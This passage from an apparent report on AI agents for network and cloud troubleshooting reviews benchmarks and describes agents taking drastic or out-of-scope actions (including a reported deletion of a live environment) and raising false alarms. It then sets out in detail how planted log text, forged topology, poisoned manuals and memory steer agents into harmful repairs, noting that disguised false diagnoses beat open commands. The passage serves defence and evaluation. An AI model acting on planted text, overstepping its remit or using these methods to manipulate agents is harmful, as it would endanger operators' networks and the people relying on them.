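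Mixed equipment seems to make the work harder. GPT-5.5 solved 67% of the tasks that involved one maker and one type of device, but only 39% of the others. The two groups contained different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. In many wrong answers, the agent found the right part of the network but blamed the wrong device. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reported something similar with earlier models, which often noticed a problem but struggled to locate it.

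Agents score higher on cloud services. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 failures in running systems. Depending on the agent and model, they diagnosed 38% to 73% of the failures and repaired 40% to 79%.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under much harsher conditions. About 60 faults hit a service within an hour, with around six active at any time, and each lasted only 4 to 12 minutes before the researchers removed it. The agent got a turn every two minutes. The best method, a fixed set of rules with no language model, repaired only 2.4% of the faults in time. Four agents running Kimi K2.5 left users with 24% to 50% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had acted. The same four reduced the harm when they ran GPT-5.6 Luna, so a buyer can't assume that a result still holds after a supplier changes the model.

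Few operators face six faults at once on a normal day, though a utility might during a storm. The results improved with fewer faults. One agent that fully handled none of the faults in the main test handled 17% in runs with only five, although those runs also differed in other ways.

### Recurring errors

Agents often give explanations that their evidence doesn't fully support. In 47 of its 60 correct diagnoses in CTBench, GPT-5.5 skipped at least one check that the experts considered necessary. Yan and colleagues had removed other commands that would have supplied the same evidence, so some of those answers were probably informed guesses.

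In one scenario from *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), a user reports in a helpdesk ticket that the gateway for four computers drops out at random, but the gateway works perfectly. Most runs on tickets like this ended correctly. In the others, the agents disproved the complaint but kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to report as the cause. SADE, an agent with extra troubleshooting playbooks, scored highest for reasoning on these healthy networks but also raised the most false alarms, so an engineer who approves fixes because the explanation is thorough would have trusted the wrong agent.

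Another common error is stopping at the first plausible cause. In one CTBench task, a firewall rule blocked a user, and a separate filter on a gateway left out the user's address. GPT-5.5 reported only the firewall rule. It missed a cause in 28 of its 66 failures. An engineer acting on such an answer might apply the correct fix, see that the user still has no connection, and undo the fix.

Agents can also mistake a symptom for the cause. Clark and colleagues built a failure in which a brief processor overload makes requests time out, and programs then retry each request up to 30 times. The retries keep the system overloaded long after the original overload ends. An agent that restarts the busiest machines may clear the overload, but the retry setting will cause another one. Stronger models seem to make this error less often. In CTBench, 16 of the 94 failures by Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came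 from listing symptoms or other surplus causes, compared with one of GPT-5.5's 66.

Some fixes ignore a dependency. For example, a router may announce a range of addresses to its neighbours only while it holds a route that an engineer entered by hand. If an agent deletes that route as clutter, other routers lose their path to those addresses. Cornetto includes this among its injected faults. Protogeros and colleagues also found that models nearly always repaired more when they were given every router's configuration than when they were given only the faulty files, presumably because the healthy files show the dependencies.

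Agents may also take a drastic step when a small one, or none, would do. Kiro's reported deletion of a live environment is an extreme case. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines what agents do when someone wrongly tells them correct work is faulty. The damage it covers includes needless rollbacks to older, defective versions and chains of further "repairs" based on the first mistake. In SRE-Marathon, 35% of the changes made by one agent running GPT-5.6 Luna touched services that the fault couldn't have affected.

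An agent can also find the fault but lose time on the wrong repairs. Claude Code identified a service running a bad software version, which called for a rollback. It first tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the safety rules rejected. It rolled the software back two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to count.

Finally, a model can invent a command, a device name or a line of configuration. Cornetto requires each edit to quote the text it replaces, and it has to handle quotes that don't exactly match anything in the file. It accepts a near match and otherwise gives the model another try. On a live router, rejecting the edit is safer than guessing what the model meant. A program can catch inventions like these fairly easily by comparing every name with the inventory, but a real but wrong name is harder to catch. In one CTBench task,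 Qwen3.7-Max described the fault correctly but placed it on a core switch instead of the adjacent firewall, and both devices exist.

### How to read a benchmark score

A buyer should first check whether anyone tested the proposed repairs. In FaulT-Bench, agents scored 0.95 out of 1 for their repairs when the ticket was accurate, far higher than any score in Cornetto. But a language model graded those repairs by reading them, while Cornetto simulated their results. FaulT-Bench's networks are also much smaller, with 4 to 32 devices.

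An agent's score on a single run doesn't show whether it fails on the same problems every time. Suppose two agents both score 85%. The first always solves the same 85% of incidents and always fails on the rest. The second has an 85% chance of solving each incident, so it gets all of three attempts right only 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating a run and comparing the answers will expose many of the second agent's errors. It won't expose the first agent's, because that agent gives the same wrong answer each time, but the operator can learn which kinds of incident not to give it. CTBench ran each task once, so it can't distinguish the two. Tseng and colleagues ran their main tests three times, and the score changed by at least half the scale between runs in 8% of agent-scenario pairs.

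A benchmark should also include cases where the right answer is to do nothing. On healthy networks with an ordinary but mistaken ticket, SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs it answered, an agent running GPT-5 in 16%, and Claude Code in 11%. When the researchers made the tickets vague and removed names and addresses, the average false-alarm rate rose to 47%. Confidently wrong tickets did less harm than vague ones because the agent could test a definite claim and reject it. Operators can therefore reduce false alarms with little effort by having the helpdesk ask which device and address a complaint concerns.

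*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) argues that the hard part of automated repair is deciding whether acting is safe enough, since models can already produce plausible fixes. Its design lets the agent choose to gather more evidence, call a person or do nothing. Most accuracy scores give no credit for these choices. In CTBench, 12 of Qwen3.7-Max's 94 failures were missing or unreadable answers. They scored zero, the same as a confident diagnosis of the wrong firewall, although an engineer who gets no answer only loses time.

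### A worked example: 200 incidents a month

Suppose an operator has 200 incidents a month and the agent recommends a fix for each. In this invented example, 85% of the recommendations are right, 10% are useless and 5% are harmful.

| Recommendation | Share | Number a month |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% | 170 |
| Useless | 10% | 20 |
| Harmful | 5% | 10 |

The 10 harmful recommendations go to the next safeguard, either an automatic check or an engineer. If it stops nine out of ten, one harmful change a month still gets through. Another agent that is right 90% of the time but harmful in 8% of cases would send 16 harmful recommendations to the same safeguard, even though it would rank higher on accuracy.

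An operator can estimate its own split by letting the agent make recommendations without acting on them and having engineers sort them into these three groups. One month gives only a rough estimate. If engineers find 10 harmful recommendations in 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. Even if they find none, the agent could still make up to three harmful recommendations in a typical month.

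### What the benchmarks leave out

Cornetto's largest network has 754 devices, far fewer than a national telecom network, and scores fell as the configurations grew. Cornetto also shows the agent exactly which required properties have failed, but few operators have a complete list of required properties to check against.

These benchmarks test routers, firewalls and cloud software, much of it common and well documented. None includes OT, so they don't measure how often an agent would be wrong about a 20-year-old pump controller. Even on a utility's ordinary routers, an agent may be less accurate than the published figures if the mix of equipment is unusual.

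The benchmarks also don't measure the long-term effects of a repair. CTBench replays recorded output, so an agent can't change anything, and SRE-Marathon ends after about 90 minutes. Cornetto checks each repair in one state of the network and doesn't test what would happen if another link failed. In the example network, an agent could move a site to router B and delete the settings for its link to router A. The repair would pass because the site could reach the control centre, but the site would have no fallback. People might not notice until the link to router B failed weeks later.

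Bilal and colleagues propose scoring the whole job, including recovery and how often a person had to step in. Until benchmarks do that, an operator can record which of the agent's repairs someone had to undo or redo within, say, three months.

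## Text planted in logs that steers the recommendation

An outsider can make a harmful repair of their choice far more likely by getting a few sentences into the logs that the agent reads. This attack, called prompt injection through telemetry, requires no password and no access to the operator's internal systems.

### Why logs contain outsiders' words

When a request to a website or another service fails, the software usually records what the requester sent. An engineer investigating a burst of failed logins needs the usernames, and one investigating missing pages needs the requested addresses. The software writes some parts of the log line itself, such as the time and the error code, and copies other parts from the requester's text. The copied parts are tainted fields, meaning parts of a telemetry record whose content an outsider can choose.

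Copying the text into the log exactly is good practice, and *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which proposes an agent for investigating intrusions, argues that cloud providers should do this. But every program that reads the log, including any language model, then receives the text.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, compare this with the more familiar kind of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or document and hopes that a model will retrieve it. Services log attacks on themselves by design, so here the attacker's text is in the evidence the model has to examine. Blocking the attack doesn't necessarily keep the text out of the logs. SecurityWeek reports in *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* that when the security start-up Tenet demonstrated such an attack in August 2026, the target's firewall blocked the malicious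 request and then logged it word for word.

Attackers have long planted misleading text in logs to hide their activity or confuse investigators. Security engineers call this log injection. It becomes more dangerous when an agent reads the logs and can change the network based on them.

A utility's logs also contain tainted fields. Its customer website records failed requests, and many routers record the username from a failed login. How much of this text an outsider can write depends on which systems they can reach. A router that accepts logins only from the control centre offers far fewer openings than a public website.

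### A false diagnosis with a matching fix

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tests which kind of planted text works. AIOps is the industry's term for using AI in IT operations. The paper's attacker doesn't know which agent or model the target uses, or which fields it logs, and can do only what any member of the public could.

The attack generally has four stages. The attacker learns from outside what software the target runs and picks a change that would weaken it. The attacker then causes errors that put text supporting that change into the telemetry. When the errors set off an alarm, or during a scheduled inspection, the agent investigates and reads the planted text along with the rest of the telemetry. If the agent recommends the change and somebody applies it, the attacker exploits the new weakness.

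The attacker plants text that gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and a fix that would make sense if that cause were real. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking normally means that an AI system finds a shortcut that looks like success without doing the job, but here the attacker supplies the shortcut. An agent investigating an incident has to produce a cause and a fix, and the planted text contains both. It doesn't openly tell the agent to ignore its instructions, a command that would conflict with the agent's task and that AI companies train their models to resist.

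### The 180 trials

The experiment used AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs complete cloud applications for agents to manage. Pasquini and colleagues attacked all three of its applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They tested two agent designs, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using a tool, and Flash, which adds workflow supervision and lessons from past failures. They ran each design on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

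The attacker pursued one of three harmful remediations:

- adding a malicious source of software, from which the system would then install programs
- replacing a program with an older version that has known security holes
- weakening a security setting, for example by switching health checks to an unencrypted connection

That gives 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each one five times on a freshly installed application, for 180 trials. An alarm went off if the application produced more than 100 errors in a minute. The agent could then read telemetry and run commands, and had 35 steps to submit a diagnosis and a fix. The attack succeeded if that fix matched the attacker's.

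| Trials | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| ReAct | 91% |
| Flash | 89% |
| Older software version | 93% |
| Malicious software source | 88% |
| Weaker security setting | 88% |

The choice of model mattered somewhat more than the choice of agent design, which hardly mattered. Planted text often looks out of place, since a log entry about a missing user would not normally contain repair advice, and GPT-4.1 was more likely to detect this. Even so, the most resistant combination, Flash with GPT-4.1, recommended the attacker's fix in 82.2% of trials.

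The attack's success rate also varied by application, though it was high on all three. The attack worked in 97% of trials on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel service. The paper's count of 13 failures in 60 hotel trials would make the last figure 78%, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion. The hotel service was harder to attack because its only tainted records were lists of web addresses, and the encoding used for web addresses happened to garble the planted text. The shop happened to produce so much clean telemetry that the agent sometimes didn't reach the planted text.

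The most successful of the three remediations, going back to an earlier software version, was also the most ordinary. It is often the right repair, as it was for the slow online service in the first section, so an engineer can't reject the recommendation on sight.

Pasquini and colleagues also ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 genuine problems, three times each, with no attacker. The agent succeeded in 18 of the 36 runs. It repeated an attacker's answer more reliably than it worked out a true one, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differed. To find a real fault, the agent has to rule out other causes, whereas planted text gives it an answer to repeat.

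In 15 further trials, the same agent was making a scheduled inspection and no alarm went off. The attack succeeded in 11. An attacker therefore doesn't have to control when the agent starts work.

### Why open commands fail

To test whether the attack needed the false diagnosis, Pasquini and colleagues replaced it with ten standard injection phrasings from public sources and kept the harmful fix. They ran each phrasing three times on the setup that had been easiest to attack, the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o. None of them worked. In just over half the runs, the agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures. In most of the others, it ignored the text and suggested something unrelated.

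If a supplier demonstrates a product by planting an obvious command in a log and the agent refuses it, anyone testing the product learns very little about how the agent would treat a plausible false diagnosis.

Pandey and Bhujang saw a similar pattern in a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, a small and older model. They gave it artificial log entries recording attacks, with planted text meant to make the attacks look harmless. Open commands never led the model to classify an attack as harmless, but text that falsely claimed the security team's authority did so 68% of the time when the system had no defences. When the model had to recommend a response, planted text led it to advise doing nothing in 0% to 39% of cases, depending on the type of text and the defences. An operator who follows that advice lets a real intrusion continue, which is a different danger from a harmful repair.

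The two researchers also built a simulated model from the results of earlier studies. It predicted that open commands would succeed 92% of the time in the undefended classification test, but none succeeded against the real model. Findings about prompt injection evidently go out of date quickly, and older results can overstate or understate the current risk.

Pasquini and colleagues tried three general-purpose injection detectors on the disguised texts. Two detected none of them, and the third detected 15%.

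### How true details support a false cause

Agents often added facts of their own to the attacker's story. In one trial, the planted text blamed the web server's software without giving a version number. The agent looked up the exact version the server was running and put it in the diagnosis, which then read as though the agent had traced the errors to that version.

The added facts are persuasive because a reviewer can check them. An engineer who finds that the agent reported the version correctly may well trust the rest of the diagnosis more. But while the correct version shows that the agent examined the system, it isn't evidence that the version caused the errors, because the server would be running that version whatever the cause.

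Suppose something similar happens on the morning that router A in the example network reports rising errors. Text planted in the logs attributes the errors to the router's current software and recommends an older release with a security hole. The agent adds the number of the current release, the date an engineer installed it and the time the errors began. The engineer on duty can confirm all three within minutes, but none of them shows whether the cause is faulty software or a failing cable. It would be more useful to check whether router B runs the same release without errors. If it does, the software is a less likely cause, but nothing in the agent's diagnosis would prompt the engineer to look.

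Requiring the agent to cite its evidence doesn't fully solve this. Bilal and colleagues warn that an agent can base its conclusions on evidence and still act wrongly if the evidence is false. The agent could cite a planted log line, and an engineer who opened the log would find it there.

Pasquini and colleagues report noticing the added detail during the trials. They didn't count how often it happened or test whether it makes people more likely to approve a bad fix. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

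The source of a fix is even harder to see when one agent reports to another. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes Tenet's demonstration with Seer, an agent built into the error-tracking service Sentry. Seer read a planted error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. A coding agent then accepted the finding and ran the attacker's software. AWS's design, in which Kiro works from another agent's finished plan, is structured similarly, but a developer reviews the edit before anything changes.

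### What the trials leave open

Pasquini and colleagues tested agents on three web services running in a cloud, not on routers or anything connected to OT. A network agent relies more on error counters and link alarms, which contain no free text, so an outsider may have fewer chances to plant text that it will read. But it has the same weakness whenever it reads a log that includes text from outsiders.

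The applications were also healthy, apart from the errors that the attacker caused. In a real outage, the true fault would leave its own evidence, which might make the agent less likely to believe the planted explanation. The attack might also work about as well, since an agent faced with a confusing incident could accept the one log entry that seems to explain everything. The trials don't show which is more likely.

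The researchers used a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to decide whether each fix matched the attacker's. They checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample. If the model were wrong 10% of the time, 20 checks would still find no mistakes about one time in eight. Comparing two fixes is fairly simple, however, and even a 10% error rate would leave the attack succeeding in most trials.

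The main limit of the 90% figure is that a trial counted as a success for the attacker once the agent proposed the harmful fix, even if an engineer would have rejected it or an automatic check would have stopped it. The main trials also ran without defences such as the filter that the paper proposes. For an operator, 90% is best read as the share of attacks that reach the next safeguard. In the earlier example of 200 incidents a month, an attacker could add harmful recommendations of their choice to the 10 that the agent makes by mistake.

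### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this experiment on models from 2026. The closest test is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which planted 32 texts in cloud logs and error reports and had eight models investigate each one five times. The models had tools that appeared to run commands but only recorded them. Some texts were obvious attacks, while others imitated a company's repair procedures.

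When the models had permission to fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command exactly as written in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Disguising the text made it more effective here too. GPT-4o did not follow one obvious text in any of five trials, but followed one that cited a fictitious company procedure in all five.

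The planted text still affected Sonnet, despite its zero. In 19% of trials, Sonnet issued some other command that Shah's test classed as dangerous, which it never did on harmless logs. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials even on harmless logs. Some of those logs described repairs that engineers had already completed, so a model that treats old repair notes as instructions can issue dangerous commands without any attacker.

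Shah also told the models to investigate and report but not to execute any fix. Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, while the other seven models did so in fewer than 2%. This result supports giving an agent less authority, but it doesn't answer the question Pasquini and colleagues raised, because Shah counted only the commands the models ran. A model that runs nothing can still recommend the attacker's fix in its report.

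Sonnet 4.6 issued none of Shah's planted commands, but a later attack suggests this resistance is fragile. Tenet's GhostJacking attack succeeded in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code running the same model. The agent changed the target's DNS records, which tell other computers where to send a domain's web and email traffic, so outsiders could have received that traffic. Of the published log attacks, this is the closest to a harmful repair on a communications network.

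The two tests differ in several ways, including the planted text and the agent's tools. Shah used a fixed set of texts written in advance. According to SecurityWeek, Tenet also ran a lab test in which one AI session kept revising an attack on another, using each refusal to find wording the target would accept. An attacker who adapts this way can find weaknesses that a fixed set misses. Tenet's success rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten attempts and Tenet sells protection for agents, but it still shows that a perfect score on a fixed set doesn't make a model safe.

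In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) attacked three commercially available models with text planted in logs. The attacks aimed to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. They succeeded 83.4% of the time on average when the models had no special defences. This shows that planted log text can corrupt an analysis, but the researchers didn't test repairs.

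Stronger models may resist planted text better, as GPT-4.1 did compared with GPT-4o, but Shah's and Tenet's results differ, so a buyer can't assume this. A buyer should ask for tests on the exact model in the product, using false diagnoses written for the buyer's kind of network.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

There appears to be no confirmed case of a hostile attacker using planted telemetry to make an operational agent carry out a harmful repair. The nearest real-world evidence is Agentjacking, an attack that researchers at Tenet reported in June 2026. They planted false error reports in Sentry for coding agents to read, and agents at more than 100 companies ran their test code, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. These agents were fixing software on developers' computers, not repairing networks, but they were in everyday use.

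The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack worked 85% of the time in controlled tests, and that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Sentry added a filter for one specific piece of text but declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible". Its position is understandable, because an error tracker has to accept reports from software running on customers' devices and can't easily tell a false report from a real crash. An operator can't count on the supplier of its monitoring system to solve this problem.

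The security firm Tenable found the same weakness in a commercial operations product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. Tenable showed that an outsider could plant malicious instructions in logs that the assistant would read when a customer asked it to explain them. Google has since patched the flaw, according to SecurityWeek.

Shah cites a related incident in which an attacker tampered with Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant, by inserting instructions to delete cloud storage and shut down machines. These instructions were in the product itself, not in its telemetry. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing tools for planting text that AI agents will read.

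The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because an attack of this kind could easily pass for an ordinary mistake. The records would show an alarm, a reasonable diagnosis and a repair that turned out to be wrong, and agents make many such mistakes without being attacked. To tell an attack from a mistake, an operator has to keep an exact copy of everything the agent read before it made its recommendation, and search it for the source of the proposed fix.

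## False topology data and altered documents

An agent that has false information about the network can recommend a harmful repair even if its reasoning is sound and nobody has planted text in the logs. In the example network, 12 wrong inventory entries are enough to cut off 12 sites.

### Sound reasoning from a wrong inventory

Router A is reporting rising errors, and the agent is looking for a fix. The inventory lists all 40 standby links to router B as usable. In fact 12 of them are down for maintenance, and nobody has updated the record. The agent reasons as follows:

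1. Router A's errors are rising, so the sites that depend on it may soon lose contact with the control centre.
2. Router B is healthy and has capacity for all 40 sites.
3. Any site with a usable standby link can reach the control centre through router B.
4. All 40 standby links are usable.
5. Therefore, if all 40 sites move to router B, every site will stay in contact.

Statement 4 is false, but the conclusion follows from the four statements, so an engineer who checked only the logic would find no mistake. When somebody applies the change, 28 sites move successfully and 12 (30%) lose contact. Those 12 had better service before the change, because a router with errors still delivers some packets and a dead link delivers none.

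The command to move the 12 sites back would have to travel over the dead links, so crews have to visit each site unless its router switches back by itself. With the two crews from the earlier example, the last site comes back after 18 hours, and the utility loses a total of 126 site-hours of contact.

A more capable model might request a test of the standby links, but nothing in the data indicates that a test is needed. Benchmarks such as Cornetto don't measure this kind of failure, because the map they give the agent matches the simulated network.

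### False inputs already cause outages

Conventional network software has the same weakness. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied the internal reports on every major outage in one large cloud provider's long-distance network between 2019 and 2024. The most common root cause, behind more than a third of the outages, was incorrect input to the controller that chooses the routes.

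In one of these outages, an update introduced a bug into the programs that collect the state of each region's links, and they began drawing the region's map without waiting for every router to respond. Another program joined the regional maps into one that was missing about a third of the available capacity. This map passed all of the controller's safeguards, which included checks that the map wasn't empty and that no region was empty. The controller then calculated the best possible routes for the network shown on the map. That network couldn't carry all the traffic, so customers' data slowed down or got stuck.

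That map left out working links, which causes congestion. The inventory in the example instead includes dead links, so traffic sent over them is lost.

The evidence comes from a single provider, although Krentsel and colleagues say engineers at other cloud companies have told them informally about similar outages. The causes they describe are bugs and bad measurements, not attacks, and the controller was not a language model. An agent that relies on the same maps would still inherit their errors.

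### Stale inventories and misreporting devices

An inventory can become outdated if nobody updates it, and anyone who can edit it can make it false. Engineers, contractors and programs that import data from other systems can usually edit it, as can an intruder who takes over one of their accounts. Maintenance records also matter because a controller's map may depend on which routers engineers have marked as out of service. If one mark is missing, the map can include a dead link.

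A router can misreport its state or its neighbours if an intruder takes control of it, an insider with administrator access tampers with it, or a supplier ships it with altered software. Bilal and colleagues warn that compromised devices may give an agent misleading logs, counters and routing messages.

A faulty device can do the same by accident. In one case that Krentsel and colleagues describe, a bug made routers send some of their measurements twice, and one of the two copies, at random, showed zero packets received. The control software treated working connections as faulty and removed them from the map.

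One compromised device can misreport only its own state and links. The device at the other end of each link keeps separate counters, which may reveal a false report, but only if something compares the two sets of counters.

### Forged links in software-defined networks

In a software-defined network, a central controller chooses the routes and the switches follow its instructions. To map the network, the controller typically sends a test message out of one switch and records a link between that switch and whichever one returns the message. It has no information about the path in between, so if something diverts the message, the controller may record a link that doesn't exist.

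*Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2015) was the first paper to describe such attacks. It showed that an ordinary computer attached to the network could give the controller a false map, and it proposed a defence called TopoGuard. Several controllers now authenticate their test messages, which makes it harder for an attached computer to forge one but doesn't help when the message is genuine and only its path is wrong.

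Chen, La Porta and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can also falsify the network map from the control side, by taking over an application or a secondary controller that is allowed to give switches instructions. The attack worked on all five open-source controllers and all nine discovery protocols they tried, and it got past the defences of the time. On a test network of 36 nodes, the false map drew over 60% more traffic flows past a point where the attacker could eavesdrop. It was still 92% similar to the true map, so an engineer who glanced at it would probably have noticed nothing odd.

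The problem is still only partly fixed. In *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization* (Chen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers examined five controllers and ten discovery protocols and found each open to at least one kind of forged link. None of the five controllers could stop a compromised switch from diverting genuine test messages. Two existing monitoring systems can detect this diversion, but neither detects the attack from the control side.

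Their own protocol disguises the test messages so that an attacker can't easily pick them out, and it confirms a new link several times before accepting it. On a network with 252 links, it typically detected a diverted message in about four seconds, but it used an average of 13 percentage points more of the controller's processor. The protocol assumes that the main controller has not been compromised.

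The example utility would face this risk only if it got its map from a controller of this kind. If its engineers maintain the inventory by hand, nobody can forge a link through the discovery protocol, but the inventory is more likely to be out of date.

### False topology in power grids

Power engineers encountered this problem earlier. A grid's control centre can't measure everything directly, so it uses meter readings and a model of how the grid is connected to calculate the most likely state of the whole system. This is called state estimation. To catch faulty meters, the software checks for readings that don't fit the rest.

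*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows that the check for bad meter readings can fail against an attacker who knows the grid's layout and controls enough meters. Altered readings that are consistent with one another can pass the check and still produce a wrong estimate of the grid's state. The 2011 journal version demonstrates the attacks in simulations of standard test grids and discusses practical constraints that limit them.

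*On Topology Attack of a Smart Grid* (Kim and Tong, 2013) shows that an attacker who alters data from certain meters and switches can give the control centre a false topology, or map of the grid's connections, without being detected. The paper derives the exact condition under which this is possible for an attacker who can see all the data, and it proposes countermeasures. Its results come from theory and simulation, not from attacks on working grids.

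A grid's map can also become wrong without an attack, for example when someone operates a breaker and the control centre never receives the report. The estimate can then be badly wrong even if every meter is accurate, and the check for faulty meters can become unreliable too.

### A poisoned history

Some systems use records of past incidents to learn which causes produce which faults. Anyone who breaks into the log store, or controls devices that send records to it, can corrupt what such a system learns. Careless record-keeping can have the same effect. If engineers have blamed router A's software for a dozen outages that a bad cable caused, an agent that learns from their reports will keep recommending new software.

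Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed agents to defend a network whose telemetry an attacker has partly corrupted. The agents respond to intrusions with actions such as isolating a machine or blocking traffic. They learn by trial and error and are not language models.

The attacker in the threat model controls some but not all of the machines. They can drop, delay, replay, invent or alter part of the telemetry, and can add a limited amount of false data to the historical logs. At least one source of telemetry remains trustworthy, and the attacker can't tamper with the agents.

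The system learns a map of causes and effects from past telemetry. The agents may take a disruptive step only after completing the investigation stages that this map requires. One agent proposes actions against the threat, while a more cautious one challenges any that lack evidence. If they disagree strongly, a person decides.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad tested the system on a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices. It caught 96.1% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three existing detectors. When they removed the map of causes and effects, the false-alarm rate rose to 59.4%.

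However, these results come from the ordinary dataset. The paper describes no separate test with manipulated telemetry or a poisoned history, so the results don't show how well the system withstands the attacker it was designed for. The 59.4% figure is also concerning because it shows how heavily the system depends on the map, which a poisoned history would corrupt.

The paper proves that if each step of an investigation has a probability of at most ρ of following a false link between cause and effect in the map, an investigation of T steps will contain at most ρ × T false steps on average. If ρ is 5%, a 20-step investigation will contain at most one false step on average. But an operator who doesn't know the true causes can't measure ρ, and successful poisoning would raise it. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad say that sustained poisoning needs further study.

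### Manuals, tickets, chat and memory

False documents can also mislead language-model agents. Gajjar and Shah (2026) point out in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* that older AI systems for telecom networks take fixed sets of numbers as input, whereas a language-model agent also reads documents. They want mobile networks to use such agents, but describe the new openings for attackers as perhaps the most critical barrier to using them in critical infrastructure.

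Reading documents can also help an agent correct a false map. In the example network, a maintenance ticket or chat message might mention the 12 dead links, which could lead the agent to question the inventory. But an agent that lets a ticket overrule the inventory can be misled by a false ticket that lists the dead links as back in service.

Bilal and colleagues treat tickets and chat as untrusted because outsiders can often influence them. They call internal repair manuals and reports on past incidents semi-trusted, because these are valuable but may be out of date or poisoned. Any employee who can edit the company wiki could alter them, as could anyone who has taken over an employee's account. An attacker might insert a false "known fix", or delay the repair by adding documents that make the agent refuse to continue.

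An altered manual is harder to spot than planted log text, because a manual exists to recommend repairs and the agent is supposed to follow it. A manual that nobody has tampered with can also be dangerous. The agent behind one of Amazon's retail outages in March 2026 had based its bad advice on an outdated wiki.

Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next. Unit 42 showed in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) that text planted on a web page could enter an agent's stored memory and influence its later sessions. The test used a travel assistant with its optional protections switched off, and Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection for AI systems. The finding still matters for repairs, because deleting the source document doesn't delete what the agent remembers of it.

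An accurate note can cause the same trouble once it is out of date. If an agent records in March that all 40 standby links work, it may rely on that record in June, when 12 of them are down. Bilal and colleagues advise, for privacy reasons, that operational agents should have no lasting memory by default. This rule would also stop old errors from carrying over. The agent would lose useful lessons too, though engineers could review those and add them to the manual.

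### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its legitimate access by someone who has less access. The agent in the example network fits this description if it can change router settings. An attacker who can't log in to a router may be able to edit a ticket or an inventory entry so that the agent makes the harmful change with its own valid credentials. The router's log would then show a command from an authorised account.

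In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy vulnerability but not prompt injection. Language models are "inherently confusable" because nothing inside them firmly separates instructions from data. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker could use any tool the agent has, and limit its tools accordingly.

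David C also recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. This works well for a customer's ticket, since the customer isn't allowed to reroute a pumping station and an agent reading the ticket shouldn't be able to either. Applied strictly, though, the rule would stop a repair agent from changing anything once it had read a log line containing a customer's words, leaving it able only to propose changes.

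The rule helps less with false topology data. The engineers who maintain the inventory are allowed to reroute traffic, so the agent would keep its full privileges while reading their mistake. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would make the 12-link error, because the inventory contains no instructions.

### Telling an accident from an attack

The 12 wrong entries could have many causes. A technician may have forgotten to mark the links as down, or an intruder may have removed the marks. The routers may have reported dead links as working because of a bug or because someone had taken them over. In each case the agent reads the same 40 entries, gives the same reasons and recommends the same change.

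Any evidence of an attack will be in records that the agent didn't write, such as the inventory's edit history and the login records of the people who changed it. Even these may be misleading, since an intruder who uses a technician's account will appear in them under the technician's name.

The engineer on duty can restore contact with the 12 sites before knowing whether the wrong entries were an accident or an attack, but someone has to find out afterwards. Correcting the 12 entries solves the immediate problem if they were an accident, but an intruder can change them again. The utility's copy of what the agent read should therefore include the map, so that someone can trace each wrong entry to the person or program that made it.

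## Filtering and cross-checking what the agent reads

An operator can control what reaches the agent and in what form, even though it can't stop outsiders from writing in its logs or keep every inventory entry correct. The five-step procedure below removes text written by outsiders from the telemetry, tests the facts that a repair depends on, and limits how much of the network map the operator shares with outside parties.

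### Step 1: Find the tainted fields

To learn which parts of its telemetry an outsider can write, the operator sends a harmless, unique string, such as "zebra7731", through every public entry point and then searches the telemetry for it. Any field that contains the string is tainted.

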